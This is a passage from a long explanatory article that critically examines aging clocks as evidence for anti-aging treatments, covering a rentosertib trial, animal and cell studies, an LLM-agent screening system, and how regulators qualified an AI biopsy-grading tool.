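The reviewers' first concern was how the 42 patients were selected. The researchers said the 42 had completed the trial without severe adverse events that forced them to stop. A reviewer replied that leaving out people who reacted badly could make the drug look better. The researchers then said their description had been imprecise and that the criteria were completing the trial, providing an exact age and consenting to the research. Six of the 42 did have serious adverse events, including two on placebo, and removing these six did not change the pattern.

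That deals with patients who became ill but stayed in the trial, not with those who left. The Next Web reports that seven stopped because of liver toxicity, and the requirement to complete the trial excludes them all. If their blood proteins also worsened, the analysis would miss the readings that counted against the drug. With only 9 to 11 patients in each group, a few missing people could noticeably change the result.

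On many of the clocks, readings moved partway back toward their starting values between weeks 4 and 12, although patients kept taking the drug. A reviewer asked why the benefit would fade if rentosertib really slowed aging, and suggested that noise might explain part of the peak. In response, the researchers examined the individual proteins and found that only 5–9% of the protein changes were temporary, while the rest lasted until week 12 or appeared later. They concluded that the drug's effects were mostly durable and that the apparent fading may come from the way the clocks work.

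This reply may be correct, but it weakens the case for the clocks. If the readings can drift back while the underlying changes persist, they don't always reflect what a drug is doing. It would then be hard to justify trusting the week 4 readings, which looked best, while explaining away those from week 12.

### Healing lungs or slower aging

The regimen that helped the lungs most, 60 mg once a day, did not do best on the clocks. After 12 weeks, patients who took it could breathe out 98.4 ml more air in one full breath, while patients on placebo could breathe out 20.3 ml less. The researchers told the reviewers that clocks trained on mortality had not detected an effect in the group taking 60 mg once a day. Of the 21 significant clock results, 9 came from patients who took 30 mg twice a day, 7 from those who took 60 mg once a day and 5 from those who took 30 mg once a day.

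The researchers proposed that two smaller doses keep the drug at a steadier level in the blood. A single 60 mg dose produces a peak two to three times as high, which may affect other enzymes. A reviewer called this explanation plausible but invented after the fact, and said the pattern could equally be noise in a small study. The researchers accepted that criticism and now present the difference as an observation about the clocks. A company that chose its dose by these clocks would have passed over the regimen with the largest improvement in breathing.

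The main dispute was over what the clocks had measured. Lung fibrosis disturbs many blood proteins that also change with age, including those involved in inflammation. Successful treatment should therefore make a patient's blood look younger, even if the drug has no effect on aging in the rest of the body. A reviewer concluded that the findings were entirely consistent with the drug treating only the disease.

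The researchers replied that improvement in lung function correlated only weakly with improvement on the clocks. The reviewer answered that lung capacity is an incomplete measure of health, since a patient whose breathing stayed the same might still have less inflammation. The researchers also argued that rentosertib affected many more of the proteins used by clocks than known markers of fibrosis. The reviewer objected that this was circular, because clocks use proteins that change with age and illness, and the researchers removed the comparison. They kept another comparison that doesn't depend on the clocks. It showed that some proteins changed under the drug in the opposite direction to their change with normal aging in a large British study. The correlation was weak, and the British participants were mostly healthy.

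Another reviewer thought the critics were asking too much, arguing that a biomarker doesn't have to cause aging to be useful, as long as it is reproducible and predicts meaningful outcomes in different settings. That is a reasonable standard, and the clocks partly meet it in prognostic studies. But this trial couldn't test whether the fall in clock scores predicted a better outcome, which a company would need to know to choose between doses.

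By the final version, the researchers had removed their claims that rentosertib slows aging in people and presented the study as a template for adding clocks to trials of treatments for disease. They satisfied the critical reviewer "mainly by backtracking on their claims." A larger trial now under way should show whether rentosertib helps the lungs. Distinguishing slower aging from healing of the lungs would require a trial in people without lung disease.

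### Uncontrolled trials and leaderboards

When reviewers asked about the rebound by week 12, the rentosertib researchers cited as a precedent TRIIM, a much smaller study published by Gregory Fahy and colleagues in 2019. Nine healthy men took growth hormone, the hormone DHEA and the diabetes drug metformin for a year to try to regrow the thymus, the organ where the immune system's T cells mature. Their epigenetic age, averaged over four clocks, was about 1.5 years lower at the end than at the start. TRIIM is an odd precedent for a fading effect because, according to its abstract, epigenetic age fell faster in the last three months of treatment.

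TRIIM drew wide attention as evidence that people could reverse their biological age, but the study had no control group. The treatment was also particularly hard to judge with blood clocks, because a therapy that aims to renew T cells may well change the mix of cells in the blood, and therefore the readings. Growth hormone calls for caution too, because mice unable to respond to it live longer than ordinary mice.

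Supplement makers have run similar studies. *Effects of a natural ingredients-based intervention targeting the hallmarks of aging* (Carreras-Gallo, Dargham and colleagues, 2025) tested a supplement without a control group. The research team came from the supplement maker SRW Laboratories, a wellness clinic and TruDiagnostic, which sells the clock tests. In TranslAGE, the same clocks changed in two studies of SRW supplements, but some clocks fell while others rose. A company could therefore advertise a younger biological age by reporting only the clocks that fell.

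Some people now compete over their readings in public. The best-known leaderboard is the Rejuvenation Olympics, which the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson launched in 2023. It ranks people by DunedinPACE, using tests from TruDiagnostic. A low score on such a list is weak evidence for the person's diet or pills, because people's scores differ a great deal anyway. Among the older Americans in Arpawong and colleagues' study, DunedinPACE averaged 1.03 with a standard deviation of 0.15. If 1,000 people like them joined a leaderboard and did nothing else, the leader would be expected to score about

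1.03 − 3.24 × 0.15 ≈ 0.54

Laboratory error explains little of this, so the leader would probably get another low score next time and might sincerely credit a habit that had nothing to do with it.

Competitors can also lower their scores without becoming healthier. Someone who takes ten tests and submits the best one lowers their score by about 0.05 through laboratory error alone, and could lower it further by avoiding tests during a cold or after a bad week. Anyone who finds a supplement that lowers the score has a reason to keep taking it, whether or not it does anything else.

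## Cell and animal experiments scored or chosen by clocks

Laboratory worms live for a few weeks and mice for two or three years, so researchers can check whether treatments that lower the age a clock estimates also lengthen life. Cells in a dish are harder to judge because they have no independent measure of health like an animal's survival. Yet much of the evidence that old cells can become young again comes from clocks.

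### A clock built from height and weight

In *Epistemic uncertainty challenges aging clock reliability in predicting rejuvenation effects*, Kriukov, Kuzmina and colleagues (2024) built a simple aging clock to show what can go wrong. They used published growth statistics to simulate the heights and weights of 1,000 boys and young men, then fitted a regression to predict age from height and weight. It predicted age well, with an average error of 2.3 years and an R-squared of 0.84.

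They then applied the clock to people with achondroplasia, a genetic condition that shortens the arms and legs. It gave them consistently younger ages, which researchers using an ordinary aging clock would call slower aging. But people with achondroplasia live about ten years less than average. The clock had been trained on people of typical proportions, for whom being shorter predicted being younger. Because a linear regression returns an age for any height and weight, its output gave no sign that the new people were different.

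### Reprogrammed cells

Biologists can turn an adult skin cell into something like an embryonic stem cell by switching on four genes, a process called reprogramming. Many researchers hope that a shorter treatment could make cells younger without erasing their identity. Clock readings usually fall during reprogramming, and researchers often cite this as proof of rejuvenation.

Kriukov and colleagues compared skin cells undergoing reprogramming with the kind of skin data used to train clocks. Of the methylation sites they tested, 86% had a different distribution in one reprogramming data set and 69% in another. Two ordinary data sets on aging skin also differed from each other at 81% of sites, so these percentages are weak evidence that cells undergoing reprogramming are unusual. A plot of the main patterns of methylation is more convincing, because it shows that the cells started close to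 the aging skin samples and moved away as reprogramming progressed.

Differences between laboratories can make clocks unreliable even without any treatment. *Multi-tissue transcriptomic aging atlas reveals predictive aging biomarkers in the killifish* describes gene-expression clocks that couldn't reliably distinguish young fish from old ones in another team's data until the researchers recalibrated them.

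Published clocks also gave conflicting results for the reprogrammed cells. Over the first 15 days, the cells' estimated age fell by 40 years on Horvath's clock but rose by 13 years on the clock by Hannum and colleagues. The latter was designed for blood, so this gap overstates the disagreement between suitable clocks. But when Kriukov and colleagues trained different types of models on the same skin data, the results still varied considerably, although most of the models showed that the cells had become younger.

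In another test, the researchers trained a model on aging skin, used it to assign ages to the reprogrammed cells, and then trained a second model on those cells as if the assigned ages were true. If reprogramming reverses the changes of aging, the second model should predict the ages of the original skin donors. When the researchers split a single skin data set, using 90% to train the first model and the other 10% in place of the reprogrammed cells, the second model's average error was 4.4 years. With the two reprogramming data sets, the average errors were 52.7 and 34.3 years.

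So most of the methylation changes that lower a clock's age estimate during reprogramming are not reversals of aging changes. Some rejuvenation could still be happening alongside a much larger change in cell type, because the second model would learn mainly from the change in cell type.

### A clock that reports its own uncertainty

Kriukov and colleagues also built clocks that give a range of plausible ages for each sample. They used Gaussian process regression, which assumes that samples with similar methylation have similar ages. For two samples *x* and *x′*, the assumed similarity is

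k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

Here *s* is how widely ages could vary before the model has seen any data, and ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The variance of the prediction for a new sample is

s² − **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**k**

where **k** lists the new sample's similarity to each training sample, K holds the similarities among the training samples, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the ordinary scatter in age. The subtracted term is the reduction in uncertainty that the training data provide.

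Suppose *s* is 20 years, σ is 3 years, and there is only one training sample. The standard deviation of the prediction is about 3 years for a new sample that matches it exactly, 16 years for one at a distance of ℓ, and nearly 20 years for one at 2ℓ, where the training sample is almost useless.

The estimated age also shifts. Far from the training data, it approaches the value set before training, which is zero in the formula Kriukov and colleagues give. An estimate could therefore fall partly because the cells are unlike the training data.

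In one reprogramming data set, the age predicted by this clock did not fall significantly by day 15. In the other, it fell significantly by day 17 (p = 0.014), but the range of plausible ages ran from 0 to about 70 years. That range is too wide to show how old the cells were, so it is not evidence that they stayed old. Kriukov and colleagues write that they are not trying to prove or disprove rejuvenation. The range also depends on the assumed similarity formula, which can make it too narrow.

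That seems to have happened with a data set on live mice. The methylation of their reprogrammed livers was much closer to normal aging and passed the backwards test. The clock rated reprogrammed old mice as significantly *older* than untreated old mice. However, each group had only five mice, and they came from a different strain than the training mice. The clock also overestimated the ages of the untreated mice, and its uncertainty estimates were not much higher than usual.

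### What reprogramming does to animals

Survival and eyesight are better evidence than a clock here, and the results so far are mixed. Kriukov and colleagues cite a study in which mice developed liver problems and died early when the reprogramming genes stayed switched on. In 2024, researchers at the company Rejuvenate Bio reported a better result with three of the four genes, leaving out the one most closely linked to cancer. Mice treated at about 124 weeks old lived for a median of another 18.5 weeks, compared with about 9 for the controls. The study was small and came from a company with an interest in the treatment, but its survival result can be interpreted without a clock.

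*Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (Max, 2026) describes how a doctor injected ER-100, a reprogramming treatment, into the eye of a man with advanced glaucoma in April 2026. Researchers can judge a treatment like this by testing the patient's vision, regardless of a clock's estimate of the age of his eye cells.

### Clocks and mice of known lifespan

Some treatments and mutations are known to make mice live longer, so researchers can check whether a clock detects them. Celemín-Capaldi, Bea and colleagues (2026), in *LivAge*, trained a clock on gene expression in 432 livers from untreated mice. In new samples from untreated mice, its average error was 1.5 months for males and 2.5 months for females. It also gave ages about 0.9 to 1.5 months higher for four kinds of mice with conditions resembling premature aging.

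The table shows how the clock did with treatments and mutations that have lengthened life in mice. The changes are relative to control mice.

| Treatment or mutation | Mice compared | Change in clock age | Significant fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames dwarf mutation | 16 | −4.1 months | Yes |
| Snell dwarf mutation | 6 | −2.5 months | Yes |
| Diet low in methionine | 6 | −3.9 months | Yes |
| Diet low in protein | 16 | −0.8 months | Yes |
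| Rapamycin for 2 months, on a high-fat diet | 16 | −4.6 months | Yes |
| No growth hormone receptor from birth | 6 | −1.3 months | No |
| Calorie restriction for 8 months | 12 | −1.4 months | No |
| Rapamycin for 8 months | 12 | −0.7 months | No |
| Acarbose | 24 | No reduction | No |
| 17-alpha-estradiol | 24 | No reduction | No |

Small numbers of mice could explain some of the misses, but the comparisons for acarbose and 17-alpha-estradiol were the largest in the table. Both are among the better-supported drugs for extending life in male mice. A laboratory that screened drugs with this clock would have discarded acarbose, even though the Interventions Testing Program, which repeats each lifespan experiment at three American laboratories, found that it lengthened the median life of males by 22%.

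Celemín-Capaldi and colleagues suggest that the strain of mouse may be responsible. They trained the clock on an inbred strain, while the mice given acarbose, 17-alpha-estradiol and the longer course of rapamycin were genetically mixed. Calorie restriction significantly lowered the clock's reading only in the inbred strain. This is plausibly a case of distribution shift, but some drugs may instead extend life through changes that a liver clock doesn't measure.

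The table can't show how often the clock wrongly indicates that a treatment extends life, because that requires treatments known *not* to. Metformin is one possible example, since it did not clearly lengthen life in the Interventions Testing Program, and it didn't significantly lower the clock's reading either, but one drug is too few to estimate a rate. The clock also requires killing the mouse for a liver sample, so nobody can check whether the mice whose readings fell most would have lived longest.

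### Drugs that lengthen life and raise the clock

*Predicting and finding geroprotective compounds through modulating conserved longevity–associated aging modules* (Huai, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious failure in worms. Its gene-expression clock, trained on untreated worms, predicted age accurately, gave higher readings to a short-lived mutant, and put a long-lived mutant about four days younger. But most worms given life-extending drugs came out older than their real age, with rapamycin the exception. An earlier worm clock from another group also failed to show the drugs making worms younger.

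Huai and colleagues think that some changes in old age are useful responses to damage, and that the drugs switch on the same responses early. Part of the evidence concerns *daf-16*, a gene that helps worms resist stress. The activity of some of the genes it controls changes during normal aging, and metformin and the antibiotic rifampicin changed it in a similar direction. Long-lived worms in which *daf-16* is unusually active were also scored as the same age as ordinary worms, or older. The same concern motivated AdaptAge, but here the scores can be compared with lifespans.

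In six-month-old mice, life-extending treatments including rapamycin also produced liver changes that resembled aging. By twelve months, the resemblance had weakened or reversed, especially in females. An early clock reading can therefore move in the wrong direction even if the treatment works, which is a reason for caution about short human trials such as the 12-week test of rentosertib.

### Learning from treatments instead of birthdays

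One solution is to train a model on what happened to treated animals. *In-silico Evaluation of Aging-Related Interventions Using Omics Data and Predictive Modeling* (2025), a review, argues that this should work better because the model learns from the same kind of comparison it will have to make. It learns how drugs that extended life differ from drugs that didn't, whereas an ordinary clock learns how young tissue differs from old.

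The main obstacle is a shortage of data. The review describes a 2024 model by Belikov and colleagues, who used records of compounds tested for their effect on mouse lifespan. They tried three inputs: the proteins each compound acts on, the changes in gene expression it causes, and its chemical structure. The protein targets gave the best predictions. Gene expression, which many clocks use, did worse, although the review notes that the researchers may have needed to select the most informative genes first. So learning from treatments doesn't guarantee that molecular changes will predict lifespan well.

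Worms offer more data because their lifespan experiments are quicker. In *Random forest classification for predicting lifespan-extending chemical compounds*, Kapsiani and Howlin (2021) used a compound's chemical properties to predict whether it would lengthen a worm's life. Their best model had an AUC of 0.815, meaning it would score a randomly chosen compound that works above a randomly chosen one that doesn't about 82% of the time. In *Predicting lifespan-extending chemical compounds for C. elegans with machine learning*, Ribeiro, Farmer and colleagues (2023) used information about the proteins each compound interacts with, which makes it easier to see why a model gives a compound a high score.

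Most of the compounds picked by a model with an AUC of 0.815 can still fail. Suppose 44 of 1,000 compounds extend life, and the model identifies three quarters of them but wrongly flags a quarter of the rest. It would flag 33 compounds that work and 239 that don't, so only 12% of its picks would work. That is nearly three times the success rate of choosing at random and could save a laboratory a lot of work, but it's far too unreliable for choosing a patient's treatment.

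Huai and colleagues sorted worm genes into groups that rise and fall together, then used 25 data sets to find the groups whose activity correlated with lifespan in treated or mutated worms. They searched a database of drug effects on human cells for compounds that shifted five of these groups in the favorable direction. Of the 15 candidates they tested in worms, 10 (67%) extended life, compared with an average of 4.4% in earlier unguided screens.

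Five of the 15 already had evidence of extending worm life, but 7 of the other 10 also worked, so the earlier evidence doesn't explain the result. The comparison with earlier screens probably overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers chose mostly compounds in common medical or traditional use and tested each at three doses. Testing randomly chosen compounds from the same pool in the same way would have shown how much the gene groups contributed. The result is still the best evidence here that gene expression can help find life-extending compounds, and it came from dropping the assumption that younger-looking gene expression is always better.

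In *Universal transcriptomic hallmarks of mammalian ageing and mortality*, Tyshkovskiy, Kholdina and colleagues (2026) used more than 11,000 samples from mice, rats, macaques and humans to train clocks. Some of these clocks predict expected mortality, taking account of how treatments changed the animals' lifespans. The mortality clocks distinguished both long-lived and short-lived animals from normal ones. Clocks trained on chronological age responded less to treatments that extend life. Such clocks also respond less to treatments in human trials.

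Even so, Tyshkovskiy and colleagues describe their clocks as correlative, likely reflecting a mixture of causes, consequences and protective responses. Fight Aging!'s *A Cross-Species Transcriptomic Aging Clock* (2026) quotes the study's abstract, which reports that immortalizing cells weakened or reversed the features associated with mortality, as reprogramming did. Immortalized cells can divide indefinitely, as cancer cells can. In liver cancer, one part of the clock gave a younger reading, while the parts that track inflammation and metabolism gave older ones. Training a clock on lifespans makes it more relevant to survival, but a dangerous change can still produce a younger reading.

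### AI agents search old experiments

The largest search of this kind is ClockBase Agent, which Ying, Tyshkovskiy and colleagues described in the November 2025 preprint *Autonomous AI Agents Discover Aging Interventions from Millions of Molecular Profiles*. They used AI agents built on large language models to apply clocks to public gene-expression data from thousands of mouse experiments, most of which had nothing to do with aging.

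One agent reads the description of an experiment, works out which mice or cells were treated and which were controls, and writes code to compare their predicted ages. Another interprets the result using published research on aging, and a third scores the treatment. The system made 43,529 comparisons from 13,211 studies, and 5,756 of the comparisons (13%) showed a significant change in predicted age. Two bioinformaticians reviewed 100 of the analyses and judged about 99% of the steps they could assess to be correct. That is good evidence that the agents ran the analyses properly, but it doesn't show that the clock measured health accurately.

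The final score is not a ranking by predicted age. It adds up points for eight things:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Biological plausibility | −50, 0 or +30 |
| Quality of the experimental model, with live mammals highest | 0 to 25 |
| Novelty of the mechanism | 0 to 20 |
| Links to known aging pathways | 0 to 15 |
| Few earlier aging studies of the treatment | 0 to 15 |
| Links to age-related diseases | 0 to 10 |
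| Rigor of the experiment | 0 to 10 |
| Prospects for use in people | 0 to 5 |

A larger fall in predicted age earns no points, and an implausibly large one can lose 50. Ouabain, a plant compound that acts on the heart, scored 123 with a fall of 5.7 on the clock's scale. The cholesterol drug fenofibrate scored 111 with a fall of 12.6, and rapamycin 105 with a fall of 7.5. The top score of 140 went to deleting a gene called E2F4, which made mice look older. (The points in the table add up to at most 130, so there also seems to be an error in either the scores or their description.)

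The score may be a sensible way to find interesting experiments, and the plausibility penalty could remove some of the lucky errors behind the optimizer's curse. But if a top candidate succeeds, that is partly due to the language model's reading of the literature, not only to the clock.

### Agreement with the longevity databases

Ying and colleagues checked their results against GenAge and DrugAge, which list genes and compounds tested for effects on lifespan. The 796 high-scoring genetic changes involved only 21 genes with a match, and the predicted direction was right for 17 of them. Of the 279 high-scoring drugs, 5 had a match, and the predicted direction was right for all 5. Random guessing would do this well about 0.4% of the time for the genes and about 3% of the time for the drugs.

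The samples are small. With 17 successes in 21, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 95%, and with 5 in 5 it could be as low as 48%. More than 97% of the candidates had no match, and well-studied treatments may be easier to get right than new ones.

A bigger problem is that the way candidates were selected could hide the clock's errors. Candidates needed at least 80 points to count as high-scoring, and the system could deduct 50 points for contradicting well-established aging biology. If the clock had wrongly found that rapamycin ages mice, the penalty might well have removed rapamycin from the comparison.

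Suppose a clock's predictions for 40 known genes are random, with 20 right and 20 wrong. If the penalty removes 16 of the wrong ones, 20 right and 4 wrong remain, an agreement of 83%, which is slightly higher than the 81% that Ying and colleagues found. Their results don't show how many wrong predictions the penalty removed, so the clock may have been much more accurate than chance. Repeating the check with every significant result, whatever its score, would help to show whether it was.

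The databases are also not fully independent of the clock. Ying and colleagues used a mortality clock trained partly on animals given treatments that change lifespan, so treatments such as rapamycin may appear in both the training data and the databases. A match in DrugAge also doesn't show that a drug lengthens life in mice, because the database includes worms, flies and other species. Two of the five matched drugs, metformin and nicotinamide riboside, did not clearly lengthen life in the Interventions Testing Program.

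Among approved drugs with a significant effect, 78 lowered predicted age and 136 raised it. Ying and colleagues suggest that many current medicines may speed up aging as a side effect. Another explanation, based on Huai and colleagues' results, is that a helpful drug can make gene expression look older, at least early in treatment. A higher predicted age could reflect either, so it isn't by itself a reason to stop taking a medicine.

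### Ouabain in aged mice

Ying and colleagues then tested ouabain in live mice, injecting 20-month-old males twice in every third week for three months. The frailty index, which combines many signs of poor health, rose in the control mice but not in the treated ones, which were significantly less frail at the end (15 or 16 mice per group). Few studies in this field have shown a real improvement like this in a measure that isn't a clock.

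The other results are weaker because they come from only four or five mice per group. The treated mice's hearts pumped more blood per minute, but a heart stimulant should do that whether or not it slows aging. Immune cells in the brain's hippocampus had a shape that suggests less inflammation, while those in the cortex showed no difference.

Some signs in the frailty index, such as coat condition and facial expression, depend on the observer's judgment. The researchers assigned mice to groups at random, but they don't report in their methods whether they hid the treatment from whoever scored the mice. An observer who expected ouabain to work could have unintentionally scored the treated mice as less frail.

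It is also doubtful that ouabain was much of a discovery. The preprint's discussion calls it a candidate "not previously studied for its anti-aging potential". Yet its results section cites earlier work, the source of the data that the AI scored, in which ouabain killed worn-out cells and improved immune and physical function in aged mice. *An AI-Based System Has Found a Potential Longevity Drug*, a news report on the preprint, notes that the new experiment followed the same protocol as that work. The researchers did extend the finding from females to males and add new measurements.

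The experiment also can't show that a lower clock reading predicts less frailty, because no mouse had both measured. The readings came from the females in the earlier study, and the frailty scores came from the new males. One success doesn't show how many of the other candidates would fail. Ying and colleagues don't report whether ouabain extends lifespan. A stronger test of ClockBase Agent would compare several of its top candidates with randomly chosen drugs, hide the treatments from the people scoring frailty, and follow all the mice until they die.

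## What drug regulators accept as a surrogate, including AI measurements

Researchers can use any clock to choose a drug for an experiment. To sell the drug as a treatment, a company needs a regulator's approval, and regulators accept only some measurements in place of a clinical outcome. In 2025, American and European regulators accepted an AI tool for grading liver biopsies in drug trials. Its grades are much easier to check than a clock's output because they follow a scale that pathologists already used.

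### Three grades of surrogate

FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* sorts surrogates by the evidence for them.

| Grade | Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Researchers are still testing whether it predicts benefit | No approval on its own |
| Reasonably likely | A strong rationale from biology or population studies, but too little clinical data | Accelerated approval |
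| Validated | A clear mechanism, and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit | Traditional approval |

The two higher grades come from American law, which FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* quotes. The middle grade leaves a lot to judgment. Before the torcetrapib trial, a biological rationale and strong population studies supported HDL cholesterol as a surrogate.

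Drug approvals based on surrogates are routine, and FDA relied on one for 45% of the new drugs it approved between 2010 and 2012. The agency's standard example is blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes.

The FDA accepts a surrogate only for a context of use, meaning a stated purpose, population and type of treatment. For example, it accepts hip bone density for women with postmenopausal osteoporosis. It sets these limits because, as Prentice explained, a marker may work for one class of drugs but not for another.

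An accepted surrogate can also miss important outcomes. FDA approves diabetes drugs because they lower HbA1c, but in 2008 it began asking manufacturers to show that new ones didn't unacceptably raise cardiovascular risk. The empagliflozin trial described earlier began in response to that request.

A company that wants to use a new surrogate can ask for a meeting with FDA. It should already have early clinical results showing that the marker responds to the drug at tolerable doses, and FDA may still ask for more research before accepting the marker. Most human trials of clocks have tested only whether the clock responds to treatment, so they would help a company get the meeting but wouldn't determine whether FDA accepts the clock.

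### Accelerated approval

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic. This pathway lets patients with serious diseases get a promising drug based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. The manufacturer must then run a trial to confirm that the drug helps patients, though AgencyIQ's *Surrogate endpoints* says this requirement exists "at least in theory".

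The cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan, an antibody that carries chemotherapy into tumor cells, has passed one confirmatory trial and failed another. In 2020 the FDA gave it accelerated approval for an aggressive form of breast cancer because tumors shrank substantially in 33% of 108 patients. In the confirmatory trial for that cancer, among patients whose cancer hadn't spread to the brain, median survival was 12.1 months with the drug and 6.7 months with standard chemotherapy. The FDA granted traditional approval in April 2021.

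That same month the drug received accelerated approval for advanced bladder cancer, after tumors shrank in 28% of 112 patients. This time the confirmatory trial failed. Tumors shrank in 23% of patients on the drug and 14% on chemotherapy, but median survival was 10.3 months against 9.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More patients on the drug died of side effects, mainly infections early in treatment. The manufacturer, Gilead, withdrew the bladder cancer indication in 2024. For the same drug, tumor shrinkage was a much better guide to survival in the first disease than in bladder cancer.

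Confirmation can also take a long time. In 2011 FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection, because women who received it were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. In a trial of 1,708 women reported in 2019, the drug neither prevented premature births nor made babies healthier, but FDA didn't withdraw the approval until 2023. In late 2022 Congress authorized FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

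For a drug that slows aging, this route would only postpone the long trial. Researchers would still have to count thousands of deaths in the confirmatory trial, and people would be taking the drug in the meantime.

### Reproducing a measurement or inventing one

Some AI models reproduce a measurement that doctors already use, such as a biopsy grade. Experts can check the model's grade by grading the same slide themselves. Other models, including aging clocks, create a new score whose meaning comes entirely from the data and the target that its designers chose. An expert can't check a clock's estimate of biological age by looking at the blood sample.

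AIM-NASH, made by PathAI, reproduces an existing measurement. It grades liver biopsies from people with MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Pathologists grade four features: fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3), "ballooning" of damaged cells (0 to 2) and scarring, or fibrosis (0 to 4, where 4 is cirrhosis). They often disagree on the grades, which makes it harder to tell whether a drug works. In AIM-NASH, one neural network marks the features on a scanned slide and another turns the pattern into grades. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reports that the training data included more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists on over 5,000 biopsies.

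EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) accepts the tool as an aid to a single pathologist for choosing patients for mid- and late-stage MASH trials and for judging the results. The opinion covers only slides from one model of scanner and the current "locked" version of the software. A major change might require a new qualification. FDA (2025) qualified the tool that December and called it the first AI drug development tool to be qualified. According to PathAI (2025), drug developers can now use it for the qualified purpose without FDA reviewing it again.

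### How the tool compared with pathologists

The main validation study used 1,501 biopsies from trials of three drugs. For each biopsy, two expert pathologists set the reference grade, with a third to break ties. The study then compared this reference with the grades from pathologists using AIM-NASH and from other pathologists working alone. It measured agreement with a statistic called weighted kappa:

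κ = 1 − (average gap between the two grades) / (average gap expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

| Feature | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | Pathologist alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Inflammation | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Ballooning | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.65 |

AIM-NASH clearly improved the grading of inflammation and ballooning, where pathologists disagree most, but made no real difference for fat or fibrosis. PathAI somewhat generously advertises it as being as accurate as a consensus of pathologists. In a comparison that EMA considered, it did slightly worse than the combined grades of several pathologists, though within the permitted margin.

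AIM-NASH made pathologists far more consistent with one another. On 79 slides that more than one of them graded with the tool, they agreed perfectly about inflammation. Without it, the kappa between pairs of pathologists ranged from −0.05 to 0.47. Some of this consistency came from the study's rules, which had pathologists reject the tool's grade when they disagreed with it by two or more grades. They disagreed by that much in fewer than 2% of cases for any feature and by one grade in 15% to 22%, so the tool's grade apparently stood in most disagreements. A single grade can matter a great deal because MASH trials commonly count a patient as improved if fibrosis falls by one stage.

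AIM-NASH was better than pathologists at recognizing fibrosis stages 2 and 3 but worse at ruling them out, so it placed more patients in those stages. Trials usually recruit people in these stages, so some participants might have milder disease than the trial is designed for.

EMA also considered past trials that PathAI had re-graded with the tool. In the trial of resmetirom, a MASH drug, re-grading lowered the number of patients counted as improved in both the treated and placebo groups but didn't change the overall conclusion. Across the re-graded trials, results shifted in both directions, and EMA saw no sign that the tool favored the drugs.

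### From biopsy grades to clinical benefit

The qualification concerns how well the tool grades a biopsy. Neither regulator's decision establishes whether a better grade leads to less liver failure or a longer life. PathAI's early proposal to FDA, *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)*, described the scores as a "Histologic-based Surrogate Endpoint", whereas the context of use agreed by EMA describes the tool as an aid for pathologists. EMA also left out the use of AIM-NASH to detect cirrhosis as a trial's final outcome, because the validation study wasn't designed to confirm that use.

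Biopsy results are only a reasonably likely surrogate in MASH. In March 2024 FDA gave resmetirom accelerated approval because more treated patients had better biopsies, and the manufacturer still has to show that treated patients have fewer serious liver problems. A 2015 study by Angulo and colleagues, which EMA's opinion cites, found that fibrosis was the only biopsy feature associated with long-term outcomes. AIM-NASH did not improve the grading of fibrosis, only of features with a weaker link to those outcomes.

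More consistent grading can still let researchers detect a real effect with fewer patients, because errors that are equally common in both groups of a trial usually shrink the measured difference between drug and placebo.

The same model can also report fibrosis on a continuous scale instead of in whole grades. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* reports that these continuous scores strongly predicted how long patients with stage 3 fibrosis lived without their disease getting worse. In a re-analysis of an earlier trial, treated patients who had responded showed a larger change in the continuous score than the placebo group (p = 0.02). The survival result shows that the score has prognostic value, but the treatment result is weaker evidence because selecting only the treated patients who responded loses the protection of randomization. Neither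 result shows that a drug's effect on the continuous score predicts its effect on survival, and the agreed context of use covers only the standard grades.

### Official guidance on AI models

In January 2025 FDA published draft guidance on AI models that companies use to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes the guidance's seven-step method for judging whether a model's output is credible. The company using the model states the question it wants to answer and the model's context of use, then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. It plans tests to match that risk, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for the purpose. An aging clock used as a trial's main endpoint would carry high risk under this method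 because the approval would depend on it.

The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and no final version seems to have followed by December. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer had both left, which made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. (Newer documents may also be harder to find, because FDA began replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its website in 2026, following an executive order.)

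The FDA and EMA jointly issued ten principles for AI in drug development in January 2026. The agencies ask developers to define the context of use, match the amount of testing to the risk, document their data and manage a model throughout its life. The principles are brief and general. JD Supra's *Model Behavior* notes that drugs developed with AI must still meet the usual requirements for quality, efficacy and safety.

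### When the treatment changes the model's accuracy

These texts address only indirectly the possibility that a treatment changes a model's accuracy. They require a model to be credible for its context of use, which in a drug trial ought to include treated patients. They deal more specifically with drift, in which a model gets worse over time as patients, equipment or procedures change. EMA describes drift as a scientific problem that nobody has satisfactorily solved, and asks companies to report the tool's continuing performance whenever they apply for approval of a drug.

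A treatment can cause a similar problem within a single trial. Suppose a liver drug does nothing for the disease but changes how tissue absorbs the stain on a slide. The trial has 200 patients on the drug and 200 on placebo, and 40 in each group truly improve. The model correctly classifies all 80, but it also wrongly counts 10% of the remaining placebo patients and 20% of the remaining drug patients as improved.

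| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Truly improved | 40 | 40 |
| Wrongly counted as improved | 16 | 32 |
| Total counted as improved | 56 (28%) | 72 (36%) |

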